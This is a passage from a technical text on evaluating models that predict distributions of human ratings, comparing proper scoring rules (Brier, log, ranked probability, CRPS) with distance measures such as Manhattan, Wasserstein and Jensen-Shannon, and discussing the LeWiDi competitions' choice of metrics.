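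Each term in the sum is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rating is 2 or lower. The expected value of each term is lowest when F(j) equals the population's share of ratings at or below j. These cumulative shares determine g, so the ranked probability score is strictly proper. Subtracting the score's entropy term leaves the sum of squared differences between the cumulative distributions of the prediction and the votes.

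The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to ratings that can take any value, such as marks on a slider. It replaces the sum with an integral of the squared difference over the whole scale. If the ratings are whole numbers, the cumulative probabilities change only at whole numbers and the two scores are equal. Another formula for the CRPS, which both Gneiting and Raftery and Waghmare and Ziegel give, is

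E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the prediction. The first term is the average distance to the vote. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best prediction would put everything on the median.

This credit matters when people polarise. Suppose half of a population rates a comment 1 and the other half 5. The expected ranked probability score is 1.0 for the true split, 1.2 for equal shares of all five ratings, and 2.0 for predicting 3 with certainty. Scoring only the predicted mean gives all three predictions the same expected squared error of 4, because each has a mean of 3. Waghmare and Ziegel note that squared error of the mean is a proper score but not a strictly proper one.

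Whether a score should depend on distance is partly a matter of judgement. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's 1979 argument that, when assessing a scientist's final conclusions, only the probability placed close to the true value should matter. They consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for sensitivity to distance.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose everyone rates a comment 4. Model A puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 1, while model B puts 50% on 4 and 50% on 3. Model A has the better Brier score (0.32 against 0.50), but model B has the better ranked probability score (0.25 against 0.48).

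The ranked probability score gives every step between adjacent ratings the same weight. If the difference between "mildly offensive" and "offensive" matters more than the other steps, researchers can give that step a larger weight. The score stays strictly proper as long as all the weights are positive and fixed in advance.

### Small minorities and near-zero predictions

In practice, the log score differs most from the other two when a model assigns almost no probability to a minority's judgement. Suppose that 5% of a population would call a remark offensive, and that one model predicts 0.1% and another predicts 10%. Their expected squared errors exceed the minimum by almost the same amount, 0.0024 and 0.0025, because both predictions are about five percentage points off. Their expected log scores exceed the minimum by 0.148 and 0.017, so the first model's excess is about nine times as large.

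With two categories, the ranked probability score is the same as the squared error. On a longer scale, the penalty for missing a minority depends on how far its rating is from the majority's. If 95% of people vote 4, 5% vote 3, and a model puts 99.9% on 4 and 0.1% on 3, its expected score is 0.0024 above the minimum. If the 5% vote 1 instead, and the model puts its 0.1% there, the excess is 0.0072. In both cases the penalty stays small even if the model gives the minority's rating zero probability.

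The log score has no such limit, so a single vote for a category with a predicted probability of zero makes the average infinite, however good the other predictions are. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, show how this sensitivity changed a ranking of ten volunteers who had each forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. One volunteer, who tended to give extreme probabilities, came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, although this figure is imprecise with so few people and questions.

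Either behaviour can be desirable for human ratings. A 5% minority may be the people whom a harmful comment targets, and a model that assigns almost no probability to their ratings makes a serious error. But those few votes may also be slips or spam, and under the log score a handful of them can determine which of two models scores better.

The log score is also essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the observed outcome, according to *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012). Suppose a model gives entailment 60% and someone votes for entailment. The log score is 0.51 however the model divided the other 40%. The Brier score is 0.32 if all of it went to neutral and 0.24 if neutral and contradiction got 20% each. Both rules give the best expected score to the same prediction, but they can rank imperfect predictions differently.

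Researchers usually avoid infinite log scores by smoothing the predictions. One method mixes each prediction with an even distribution, for example

f′(c) = 0.99f(c) + 0.01/C.

With three categories, a prediction of 0% becomes 0.33%, and a vote for that category gives a log loss of 5.7. The adjustment adds little loss when the model was right to be certain, since a prediction of 100% becomes 99.3% and the loss rises from zero to 0.007.

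The amount of smoothing should be part of the published method. Some software replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹², which gives a penalty of 27.6 for each vote in a category the model had assigned zero. Two evaluations of the same model can report very different average scores only because they used different minimum values. Smoothing inside the evaluation also slightly changes which raw prediction scores best. With 1% smoothing and two answers, a model has to output 0.702 for its smoothed prediction to equal a true share of 0.7.

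Smoothing the votes can reward models for predicting the wrong probabilities. A common method adds one imaginary vote to each category before calculating the shares. With five real votes, two categories and a true probability of g = 0.7 for one of them, that category's smoothed share averages (3.5 + 1)/7 = 0.64. A model then gets the best expected score by predicting 0.64 instead of 0.7. The log score doesn't need smoothed votes, because it remains finite when a category has no votes, as long as the predicted probabilities are positive.

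### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines several strengths and weaknesses, which a decomposition from meteorology separates. Take items with two answers and the same number of votes each, and group together all items with the same prediction. If group b has n_b of the N items, its prediction is f_b, its average share of "yes" votes is v_b and the overall share is v, then

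average Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(f_b − v_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(v_b − v)² + v(1 − v).

The first term, reliability, measures the gap between predictions and vote shares, so a high value is bad despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how well the predictions separate items with high shares from items with low ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the votes and equals the score of a model that predicts the overall share for every item.

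In a hypothetical collection, 90% of people object to each remark in one half and 30% object to each remark in the other. There are enough votes to make sampling noise negligible, and the overall share of objections is 60%.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.6 for every remark | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Predicts 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
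| Predicts 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first model has perfect reliability but provides no information about individual remarks. The third separates the remarks as well as the second does and scores worse than the second only because its predictions are slightly too extreme. A fixed adjustment to its outputs could correct that, but no adjustment could give the first model the resolution it lacks.

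A model can therefore have good reliability without predicting g for each item, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. If the population distributions were known, the expected Brier score could be divided more informatively into the average of (f − g)² and the average of g(1 − g). For the first model these parts are 0.09 and 0.15. The 0.15 comes from disagreement about individual remarks, and no model can remove it.

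The formula is exact only when the predictions within each group are identical. Most models give nearly every item a different prediction, so researchers group similar predictions into bins, and the three terms no longer add up exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel generalize the formula to any proper scoring rule, using that rule's divergence or entropy for each term.

The uncertainty term also makes raw scores from different datasets hard to compare. A score of 0.15 is the best possible in this collection but would be poor on items everyone agrees on. Forecasters often report a skill score instead, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. If the reference forecast is 0.6 for every remark, which scores 0.24, and a perfect score is taken to be zero, the second model has a skill of (0.24 − 0.15)/0.24, or 37.5%, although no better prediction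 of g exists. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, they cite Murphy's result that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Matching the score to a decision

Under every strictly proper score, g is the best prediction. Real models don't predict g exactly, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores may rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Collecting more votes therefore won't settle which score to use, but the intended use of the predictions can.

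In the earlier example, a website removes a post when more than 30% of its readers would object. This rule minimizes the average loss if leaving a post up incurs a loss of 0.7 for each reader who objects, and removing it incurs a loss of 0.3 for each reader who doesn't. If a fraction g of readers object, the average loss per reader is 0.7g for leaving the post up and 0.3(1 − g) for removing it, and the two are equal at g = 0.3. For any other threshold t, the corresponding losses are 1 − t and t.

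The website acts on f because it doesn't know g. If f and g are on the same side of the threshold, it makes the right decision and the error in f adds no loss. If they are on opposite sides, the wrong decision increases the loss by |g − t| per reader. The increase is therefore small for a mistake about a post to which 31% of readers object, and large for leaving up a post to which 90% object.

Schervish connected these decisions to scoring rules in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for two answers is a weighted mixture of such costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

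S(f, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, with t running from f to 1,

S(f, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to f.

The weight w(t) expresses how much decisions at threshold t matter. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) states the same result for proper scoring rules in general. The philosopher Levinstein explains it by considering someone who does not yet know which decisions they will face. They can value a probability by averaging the losses from the decisions it might lead to, and this average is a proper scoring rule.

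The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, w(t) = 2, which makes the first integral (1 − f)² and the second f². The log score has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which makes the first integral −log f. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 4.8 at 30% and 101 at 1%. The log score is therefore a natural choice if someone will act on very small or very large shares, for example by sending a post to a specialist when 1% of readers would see a threat in it. For a website whose threshold might be anywhere between 20% and 60%, most of the log score's sensitivity near zero is irrelevant.

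If the threshold is certain to stay at 30%, the website can score the decision directly. Each vote adds a penalty of 0.7 if the model would leave the post up and the annotator objects, 0.3 if the model would remove it and the annotator does not object, and nothing otherwise. This score can reverse the Brier score's ranking of two models. Suppose that 35% of readers object to a post, model A predicts 25% and model B predicts 55%. A's squared distance from the true share is 0.01 and B's is 0.04, but only B leads to removal, which is the right decision because 35% is above the threshold.

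This score is proper but not strictly proper, since every prediction above 30% has the same effect. A good result at 30% provides little assurance if the website later moves its threshold to 50%. Merkle and Steyvers describe a compromise, a family of rules with

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

The ratio α/(α + β) expresses the relative seriousness of the two mistakes, and a larger sum α + β concentrates the weight more. For the website, α = 3 and β = 7 would centre the weight on 30% while still covering the thresholds around it. If the weight is too concentrated, the rule remains strictly proper but distinguishes poorly between predictions far from the threshold. With α = 30 and β = 90, predictions of 50% and 85% get almost the same score.

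The choice of weight can change the result of a comparison. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 volunteers with the crowd's average forecast, which beat 519 of them under the Brier score but only 333 under a rule that emphasised low-probability forecasts. They recommend choosing the cost ratio first and report that, when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining details usually matter less. Their advice is based on forecasts of world events with two outcomes, and nobody has shown that it applies to human ratings.

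The same reasoning extends to more options. For example, a website that can also attach a warning has two thresholds instead of one. Parry and colleagues show that almost any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule. The rule selects the action that would be best if f were correct, then scores f by the loss from that action given the actual outcome. On an ordinal scale, the ranked probability score gives equal weight to every threshold and every cut-off. If a website's decision depends only on whether a rating is 4 or 5, it could score that cut-off alone.

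Researchers should apply the costs to individual votes rather than apply the threshold to ĝ and count wrong decisions. Suppose each post has three votes. One objection makes the observed share 33%, which is above the 30% threshold, so removal appears justified whenever anyone objects. The chance of at least one objection exceeds one half once g is above 21%, so a model would match these apparent decisions most often by removing posts above 21%, not 30%. Scoring each vote with the costs of 0.7 and 0.3 avoids this bias, because the expected cost is correct for any number of votes.

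### Costs for individual items

A model can match human distributions closely and still make a worse decision, as model A does at the 30% threshold. Kang and Mussmann (2026) argue more generally, in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, that scores for predicted distributions measure whether the model's output matches the human distribution, not whether the model decides well. If annotators split six to four on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, but if all ten agree, the wrong label is a clear failure.

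Their alternative, normalised excess cost, gives each item i a signed value Δ_i. The sign is the correct label and the size is the cost of getting it wrong. The metric adds up the costs of the items that a model gets wrong and divides by the total cost of all items. For items with several votes, they use

Δ = log((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)),

where the added votes keep the result finite when annotators agree unanimously. A six-to-four split costs 0.34 and a ten-to-none vote costs 2.40. A side effect is that unanimous votes become more expensive when more people take part: five to none costs only 1.79.

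Kang and Mussmann tested the metric on online comments, images of injured turkeys, health records and plant photographs. On the comments, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but an excess cost of only 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that divided people. The two figures were much closer on the plant photographs, at 11.7% and 10.4%, but there the costs came from an AI model's confidence ratings instead of human votes. Giving costly items more weight during training reduced the excess cost on the turkey images from 4.2% to 3.6% but raised it on the plant photographs from 10.4% to 11.1%.

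A proper score is an average of decision losses, so Kang and Mussmann draw too sharp a contrast between matching a distribution and deciding well. They are right, though, that one average distance between distributions cannot show how a model will do at every threshold. In one version of their metric, the loss for choosing the minority label is the vote margin, which is 0.2 for a six-to-four split and 1 for a unanimous vote. This equals the increase in error rate against individual votes, since the minority label in a six-to-four split agrees with four voters instead of six. On a fixed set of votes, this version therefore ranks models in the same order as their average error rate against individual votes, which is the proper but not strictly proper score in the first table. That score puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. On the comments, this version of the metric gave an excess loss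 of 1.6%, close to the 1.8% from the logarithmic version.

Matching g also limits the loss from any decision about two answers. The decision is wrong only if the threshold t lies between f and g, so the extra loss, |g − t|, can't exceed |f − g|. Acting on a prediction within five percentage points of g therefore adds at most 0.05 to the loss per reader, whatever the threshold. Making the right decision at one threshold doesn't limit the loss at others. If 55% of readers object to a post, predictions of 51% and 99% both lead to the right decision at a threshold of 50%, but only the first does at 60%.

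In Kang and Mussmann's experiments, the two approaches mostly agreed. The rank correlation of excess cost was about 0.90 with the Brier score, 0.85 to 0.89 with the log score, and 0.95 to 0.98 with the plain error rate. On the comments, it was only 0.02 with a measure that puts extra weight on finding toxic comments. Changing which kind of mistake received the larger penalty therefore mattered far more than changing from probabilities to labels. A website with a 30% threshold could use their framework by setting Δ to the observed share of objections minus 0.3, which gives the same ranking as applying penalties of 0.7 and 0.3 to the individual votes.

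Penalties based on disagreement also assume that mistakes on items that divide annotators do little harm. Kang and Mussmann caution that this could excuse poor performance on items that are difficult because they affect marginalised groups with few members among the annotators. They recommend recruiting a diverse pool of annotators, reporting who was in it, and checking whether low penalties coincide with particular groups before using the penalties in an evaluation.

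## Distances between distributions and the predictions they reward

Many papers on human ratings score a prediction by the distance between the predicted distribution f and the observed distribution ĝ, averaged over the items, rather than vote by vote. Some of these distances are proper scores with the entropy term subtracted, so predicting the population distribution g gives the best expected result. The other distances can favour a clearly wrong prediction when each item has only a handful of votes.

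### The common measures

The five original votes for the parachute pair gave ĝ = (0.6, 0.4, 0). For a prediction of f = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the usual measures give these values:

- Manhattan distance, Σ |f(c) − ĝ(c)|, is 0.20. It runs from 0 to 2.
- Total variation distance is half of that, 0.10, and runs from 0 to 1.
- Soft accuracy, Σ min(f(c), ĝ(c)), is 0.90. It is the overlap of the two distributions, so higher is better.
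- Euclidean distance, √Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))², is 0.14.
- Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ (√f(c) − √ĝ(c))²), is 0.23.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½KL(f‖m) + ½KL(ĝ‖m), is 0.037. Here m is the average of f and ĝ, and KL(a‖b) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ a(c) log(a(c)/b(c)).

Soft accuracy, the overlap between two distributions, equals one minus their total variation distance, so the two measures contain the same information. This follows because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and each distribution adds up to 1.

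The prediction moves 10% of the probability from entailment, which most annotators chose, to contradiction, which none of them chose. Manhattan distance counts the two errors equally. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, which magnifies differences near zero, so the error on contradiction accounts for 96% of the sum. Jensen-Shannon divergence also penalises that error more heavily than the one on entailment.

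Published Jensen-Shannon values are easy to misread. With base-2 logarithms, the value above becomes 0.053 and the maximum is 1 instead of 0.69. Some researchers, including Pandita and colleagues, report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here would be 0.19 with natural logarithms or 0.23 with base 2.

Unlike the measures above, Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, depends on the order of the categories. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For ratings on a scale from 1 to C, it equals Σ |F(j) − Ĝ(j)|, summed over j from 1 to C − 1, where F and Ĝ are the cumulative distributions of the prediction and the votes. If a model puts all its probability on one rating and everyone gives another, the Wasserstein distance is the number of steps between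 the two ratings, while the total variation distance is always 1. With two categories one step apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance, so it ranks models exactly as Manhattan distance does, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes for binary datasets.

### Distances that favour the population distribution

Climate scientists have a similar problem. A climate model produces a distribution of, for example, the hottest day of the year, and researchers have only a few decades of real temperatures to compare it with. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, asked which distances are safe for such comparisons. They call a divergence d k-proper if

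E d(g, ĝ) ≤ E d(f, ĝ)

for every f and g, where E is the average over samples of k observations from g. In terms of human ratings, no prediction should have a lower expected distance from k votes than the population distribution has.

Their main theorem states that every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. The proof takes a few lines. Such a divergence is the average score over the votes minus the entropy term:

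d(f, ĝ) = S(f, ĝ) − S(ĝ, ĝ).

The expected value of S(f, ĝ) is S(f, g), because each vote has distribution g. The expected value of S(ĝ, ĝ) is some number that does not depend on f. Subtracting the expected divergence of g from that of f therefore cancels the entropy terms and leaves

E d(f, ĝ) − E d(g, ĝ) = S(f, g) − S(g, g),

which is never negative, by the definition of a proper scoring rule. The right-hand side is also d(f, g), so a model's expected excess over a perfect prediction is exactly its divergence from the population distribution. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that the votes need not be independent. It is enough that each one has distribution g.

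The theorem covers the squared Euclidean distance, which comes from the Brier score. It also covers the sum of squared differences between cumulative distributions, known as the Cramér distance or integrated quadratic distance, which comes from the ranked probability score. It covers the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which comes from the log score, but only in the direction from the votes to the prediction, KL(ĝ‖f), because the average log score weights each category by its share of the votes.

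Waghmare and Ziegel give the same order. The preprint of the climate paper prints the arguments in reverse, as KL(f‖ĝ), which fails on small samples. If some category has no votes, KL(f‖ĝ) is infinite for every prediction that gives the category any probability. With two categories, g = 0.9 and five votes, all five annotators agree 59% of the time, and every prediction except complete certainty in their answer then gets an infinite penalty. In the correct order, a category without votes adds nothing to the sum.

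Many other distances are only asymptotically proper, which means that g does at least as well as any other prediction when the number of votes grows without limit. A distance meets this weak requirement if its value for the correct prediction stays bounded and shrinks to zero as votes accumulate, as Wasserstein and Hellinger distances do. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise against relying on asymptotic propriety because researchers can rarely tell whether their k is large enough.

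Their counterexample for Wasserstein distance can be adapted to a slider. Suppose people's marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and researchers collect one mark. The correct prediction, an even spread, has an expected distance of 1/3 from that mark, while a prediction that everyone will choose exactly 0.5 has an expected distance of only 1/4. In simulations, a prediction concentrated on k evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution for every k up to 25. For Hellinger distance, they use two categories and g = 0.25. The expected distance from one vote is 0.451 for the correct prediction and 0.377 for a prediction of 0.10. In simulations with 2, 5, 6 and 10 votes, the prediction of 0.10 also had the lower expected distance.

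Squaring the Hellinger distance does not solve the problem. With one vote, the best prediction under the squared version is g²/(g² + (1 − g)²), which is exactly 0.10 when g = 0.25.

### Yes-or-no judgements with five votes

For a yes-or-no judgement, total variation distance is |f − ĝ|, where f and ĝ are now the shares answering "yes". Raising f slightly increases the distance in every sample where ĝ is below f and reduces it in every sample where ĝ is above f. The expected distance is therefore lowest when f is the median of ĝ, with half of the samples on each side. The mean of ĝ is g, but its median usually differs from g.

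Suppose that 90% of a population would call a remark offensive and that five people vote. The probability that all five say "offensive" is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the median of ĝ is 1. A prediction of 100% has an expected distance of 0.100, while the correct prediction of 90% has an expected distance of 0.118. The next table gives the expected values of six distances in this case.

| Distance | Predict 80% | Predict 90% (correct) | Predict 100% |
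|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| Euclidean | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| Hellinger | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.146 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Kullback-Leibler, KL(ĝ‖f) | 0.143 | 0.106 | infinite |

The first three distances favour a model that assigns the 10% minority a probability of zero. With five votes, the median of ĝ is always a multiple of 20%, so total variation distance favours a prediction of 60% when the true share is between 50% and 69%, 80% when it is between 69% and 87%, and 100% above that. For any number of categories, if more than 87% of a population would choose one label, the best prediction for five votes is 100% for that label. With k votes, the gap between the median and g is always smaller than 0.7/k, so with 100 votes the error is less than one percentage point. With one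 vote, the best prediction is the majority label.

Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder form of the same fault. The 90% prediction beats the other two in the table, but 94% would do better still. With one vote and g = 0.7, the expected divergence is lowest near f = 0.82, at 0.179, compared with 0.185 at the correct value of 0.7. Taking the square root, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, makes the fault much worse. In the one-vote case, the expected distance is 0.415 for the correct prediction and 0.250 for a prediction of 100%.

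Euclidean distance and its square always give the same ranking of two predictions against a given set of votes, but their averages over samples or items can give different rankings. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, which stops a model from gaining by gambling that the votes will be unanimous.

The same problem occurs on ordinal scales. Suppose 90% of people would rate a pair of questions 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, the other 10% would rate it −4, and four people vote. The expected Wasserstein distance to the distribution of their votes is 1.05 for the correct prediction and 0.80 for a prediction that everyone will answer 4.

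Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved a general version of this result for machine learning. For any sample size, there is a yes-or-no distribution with real disagreement for which the prediction with the lowest average Wasserstein distance to the samples shows no disagreement. They recommend the Cramér distance, which is also sensitive to the order of the outcomes but is based on squared gaps between cumulative distributions. Among distances that add up a power of these gaps, only the square gives the right answer on average. They also trained networks to predict a song's year, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numerical features. The network trained on the Cramér distance had a lower Wasserstein distance to the test data than the one trained on Wasserstein distance.

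How much this distorts real comparisons depends on the models. If one model is 30 percentage points off on most items and another is 5 points off, any of these distances will probably rank them correctly. A wrong ranking is most likely when the models are close, items have few votes and most items are fairly clear, because a model can then lower its average distance by rounding its predictions towards certainty.

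### The case against cross-entropy

Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several organisers of the LeWiDi competitions, made a different recommendation in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*. They listed properties that a measure should have and checked four measures against them for binary labels. Manhattan and Euclidean distance satisfied all of the properties, and cross-entropy satisfied only two. The table below gives their verdicts, plus a last column for squared Euclidean distance that is not in the paper.

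| Property | Cross-entropy | Manhattan and Euclidean | Jensen-Shannon | Squared Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: swapping prediction and target changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Boundedness: the score has a finite range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle inequality: a detour through a third distribution is never shorter | no | yes | yes | no |
| Transitivity: if A is closer to the target than B is, A is also closer to B than the target is | no | yes | no | no |
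| Sum invariance: adding a constant to both shares does not raise the score | no | yes | no | yes |
| An exact match gets the lowest score for its target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The smaller error in the share gets the lower score | no | yes | no | yes |
| All exact matches get the same score | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale sensitivity: multiplying both shares by a constant changes the score by at most a power of it | no | yes | yes | yes |

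Some of the paper's verdicts are wrong. Manhattan distance does not satisfy transitivity as the paper defines it. If the target is 0.9 and the predictions are 1 and 0.7, the prediction of 1 is closer to the target, but the two predictions are further from each other than either is from the target. Euclidean distance fails in the same way. Any sensible distance will fail when the target lies between two predictions, so the property is not a useful test.

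Cross-entropy is also unbounded. Rizzi and colleagues give the prediction (1, 0) a cross-entropy of 2.76 for a target of (0.9, 0.1). The true value is infinite, but replacing the zero with 10⁻¹² gives 2.76. They acknowledge that evaluators usually bound the measure by smoothing and that the choice of method strongly affects the values. Their Jensen-Shannon values are square roots of the divergence they define, so they satisfy the triangle inequality, which the divergence itself does not.

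Their most persuasive example uses the same target, (0.9, 0.1). The prediction (1, 0) is off by 10 percentage points and (0.7, 0.3) by 20, yet cross-entropy scores the first much worse, at 2.76 against 0.44. Jensen-Shannon distance also scores it worse, but only slightly, at 0.190 against 0.180. The log score usually penalises a missed minority heavily, which suits some uses. Someone who mainly cares about the size of the error in the share can use squared Euclidean distance instead, which gives 0.02 for the first prediction and 0.08 for the second.

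Another complaint is that cross-entropy penalises perfect predictions. A prediction that matches the votes exactly scores 0.69 when they split evenly and 0.33 when they split nine to one, which makes averages hard to interpret. Subtracting the entropy of the votes brings both scores to zero without changing how models rank on the same items.

An evaluation doesn't need a measure that is symmetric or satisfies the triangle inequality, though both are reasonable requirements for a map of distributions. Every model is compared directly with the same votes, so no comparison goes through a third distribution. The votes and the prediction also have different roles, since only the votes vary by chance. Some proper scores do have a symmetric divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, these are exactly the kernel scores, a family that includes the ranked probability score, and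 that the square root of such a divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. Averaging the divergence and then taking the root gives a value on the familiar scale without changing the ranking.

Sum invariance and scale sensitivity resemble two conditions that Bellemare and colleagues set for distances. Their conditions concern the outcomes, so shifting every rating by the same amount should not increase a distance, and halving the unit of the scale should reduce it. The list above applies the conditions to probabilities, where they make little sense, because doubling both shares in a distribution no longer gives a distribution. Bellemare and colleagues' third condition is that a distance computed from samples should lead to the right answer on average. The list by Rizzi and colleagues has no similar condition. They treat the observed share as the real probability, so they do not consider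 what happens with five votes.

For binary labels, Euclidean distance is Manhattan distance divided by √2, so both should rank teams the same way. This explains what they found when they re-ranked the teams from the 2023 LeWiDi competition, which had four binary datasets, under each measure. Replacing cross-entropy with Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of teams, by 2.1 places on average, while replacing Manhattan with Euclidean distance changed the rank of 2%, presumably because of rounding or ties. They did not try the squared distance, so the result shows that the choice of measure matters but not which ranking was closer to the truth.

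Rizzi and colleagues found Manhattan and Euclidean distance unsatisfactory for more than two categories. For a target of (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), Euclidean distance prefers (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which has the wrong top label, to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), which has the right one. They would like a measure that always prefers predictions with the right top label. But if 50% of a population chooses one label and 40% another, a sample of a few votes will often put the two in the wrong order. Such a measure would also make scores depend on the majority label again, which soft evaluation was meant to avoid.

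### The change of metric in LeWiDi

The LeWiDi competitions of 2021 and 2023 scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy. For the 2025 edition, the organisers switched to Manhattan distance for the irony (MultiPICo) and inference (VariErr NLI) datasets, and to Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, which have ordinal ratings. Leonardelli and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis as the reason. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of ratings, which did not matter in the earlier editions because they had no ordinal labels.

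The organisers judged the new measures intuitive and robust. A score of 0 always means a perfect match with the votes, and on ordinal scales a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. They mention the drawback that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so scores from different datasets are not comparable. They do not discuss the effect of having few votes, which should be large on their datasets because these average only about four or five votes per item.

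Competitors optimise for the official metric. For example, one of the two teams that tied for first place on the irony data trained its model on absolute error to match that metric. Training on absolute error moves predictions towards the median of the votes, so the model learns to overstate agreement where people mostly agree. The overall leaderboard gives only Manhattan and Wasserstein distances, so it doesn't show whether a proper score would have changed the ranking.

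The organisers could have met most of their aims by using squared Euclidean distance for nominal labels and the Cramér distance for ordinal ones. Both are bounded, give zero for an exact match and need no smoothing. The Cramér distance also takes the order of the ratings into account. The available votes are enough to calculate both.

Recent papers use different measures. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports Manhattan distance and a "soft Brier score", which is the squared Euclidean distance. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Brier score, and shows that a measure based on single labels can miss large differences between models. Two ways of training a model to recognise emotions in speech had almost the same average recall per emotion, 0.731 and 0.736, but their divergences from the listeners'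 votes were 1.22 and 0.51.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five models that use information about individual annotators and found that the best one depended heavily on the metric. Proper scores can also rank imperfect models differently, so a change in ranking does not by itself show that a metric is wrong.

### Soft accuracy and the judgement of lawyers

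*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) proposes soft accuracy as a score that a model's users can understand without training in statistics. A value of 70% means that the model predicted 70% of the judgement distribution correctly. If, for each item, the annotators all choose the same label and the model gives one label all the probability, soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. The idea comes from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image may be part land and part water.

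For tasks in which an item can have several labels at once, they use soft micro F1:

2 Σ min(f(c), ĝ(c)) / Σ (f(c) + ĝ(c)),

with both sums running over all items and labels. If 90% of lawyers say that a text concerns a tenancy and 40% say that it concerns a dispute between neighbours, and the model predicts 70% and 50%, the score is 2 × (0.7 + 0.4)/(1.2 + 1.3), or 0.88. The ordinary F1 score first turns every share above 50% into a yes and every other share into a no.

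Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, had already developed this score for recognising sounds in recordings. They were responding to a competition that converted annotators' vote shares into yes-or-no labels at 50%. Six of the 17 kinds of sound dropped out of the evaluation because too few segments passed the threshold. They constructed an example in which the predictions and vote shares were all close to 50% but on opposite sides of it, and the ordinary F1 score was 0 while the soft version was 84%.

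These scores are easy to explain, but they have the same weakness as Manhattan distance. With single labels, soft micro F1 equals soft accuracy, which is one minus the total variation distance. With several labels and one annotator per item, the numerator and denominator of soft micro F1 are both linear in each predicted share, so the best score can always be reached with predictions of only zeros and ones. Soft accuracy describes well how closely a model matched a set of votes, but it is less reliable for choosing between models when each item has only a few votes.

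Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy never exceeds one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, using logarithms to base 2. Their proof relies on an inequality that Lin published in 1991, which a guessing game can explain. One player tosses a fair coin and draws a label from f if it lands heads and from ĝ if it lands tails. A second player sees only the label and guesses how the coin landed. The best guess is wrong with probability ½ Σ min(f(c), ĝ(c)), which is half the soft accuracy. The guesser's remaining uncertainty about the coin, measured as entropy in base 2, averages one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The chance of a wrong guess is at most half of that average uncertainty, and doubling both sides gives the bound.

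The two scores can differ considerably. If the votes split evenly and a model predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.70 and the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues consider the second figure misleading because it is so close to 1. It can mislead readers, but the compressed scale does not change which model ranks higher. In their simulations with random distributions, the correlation between the two scores was always above 0.9. The two scores also rank real models similarly. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared four language models with human annotators, and total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence never put two of them in opposite orders.

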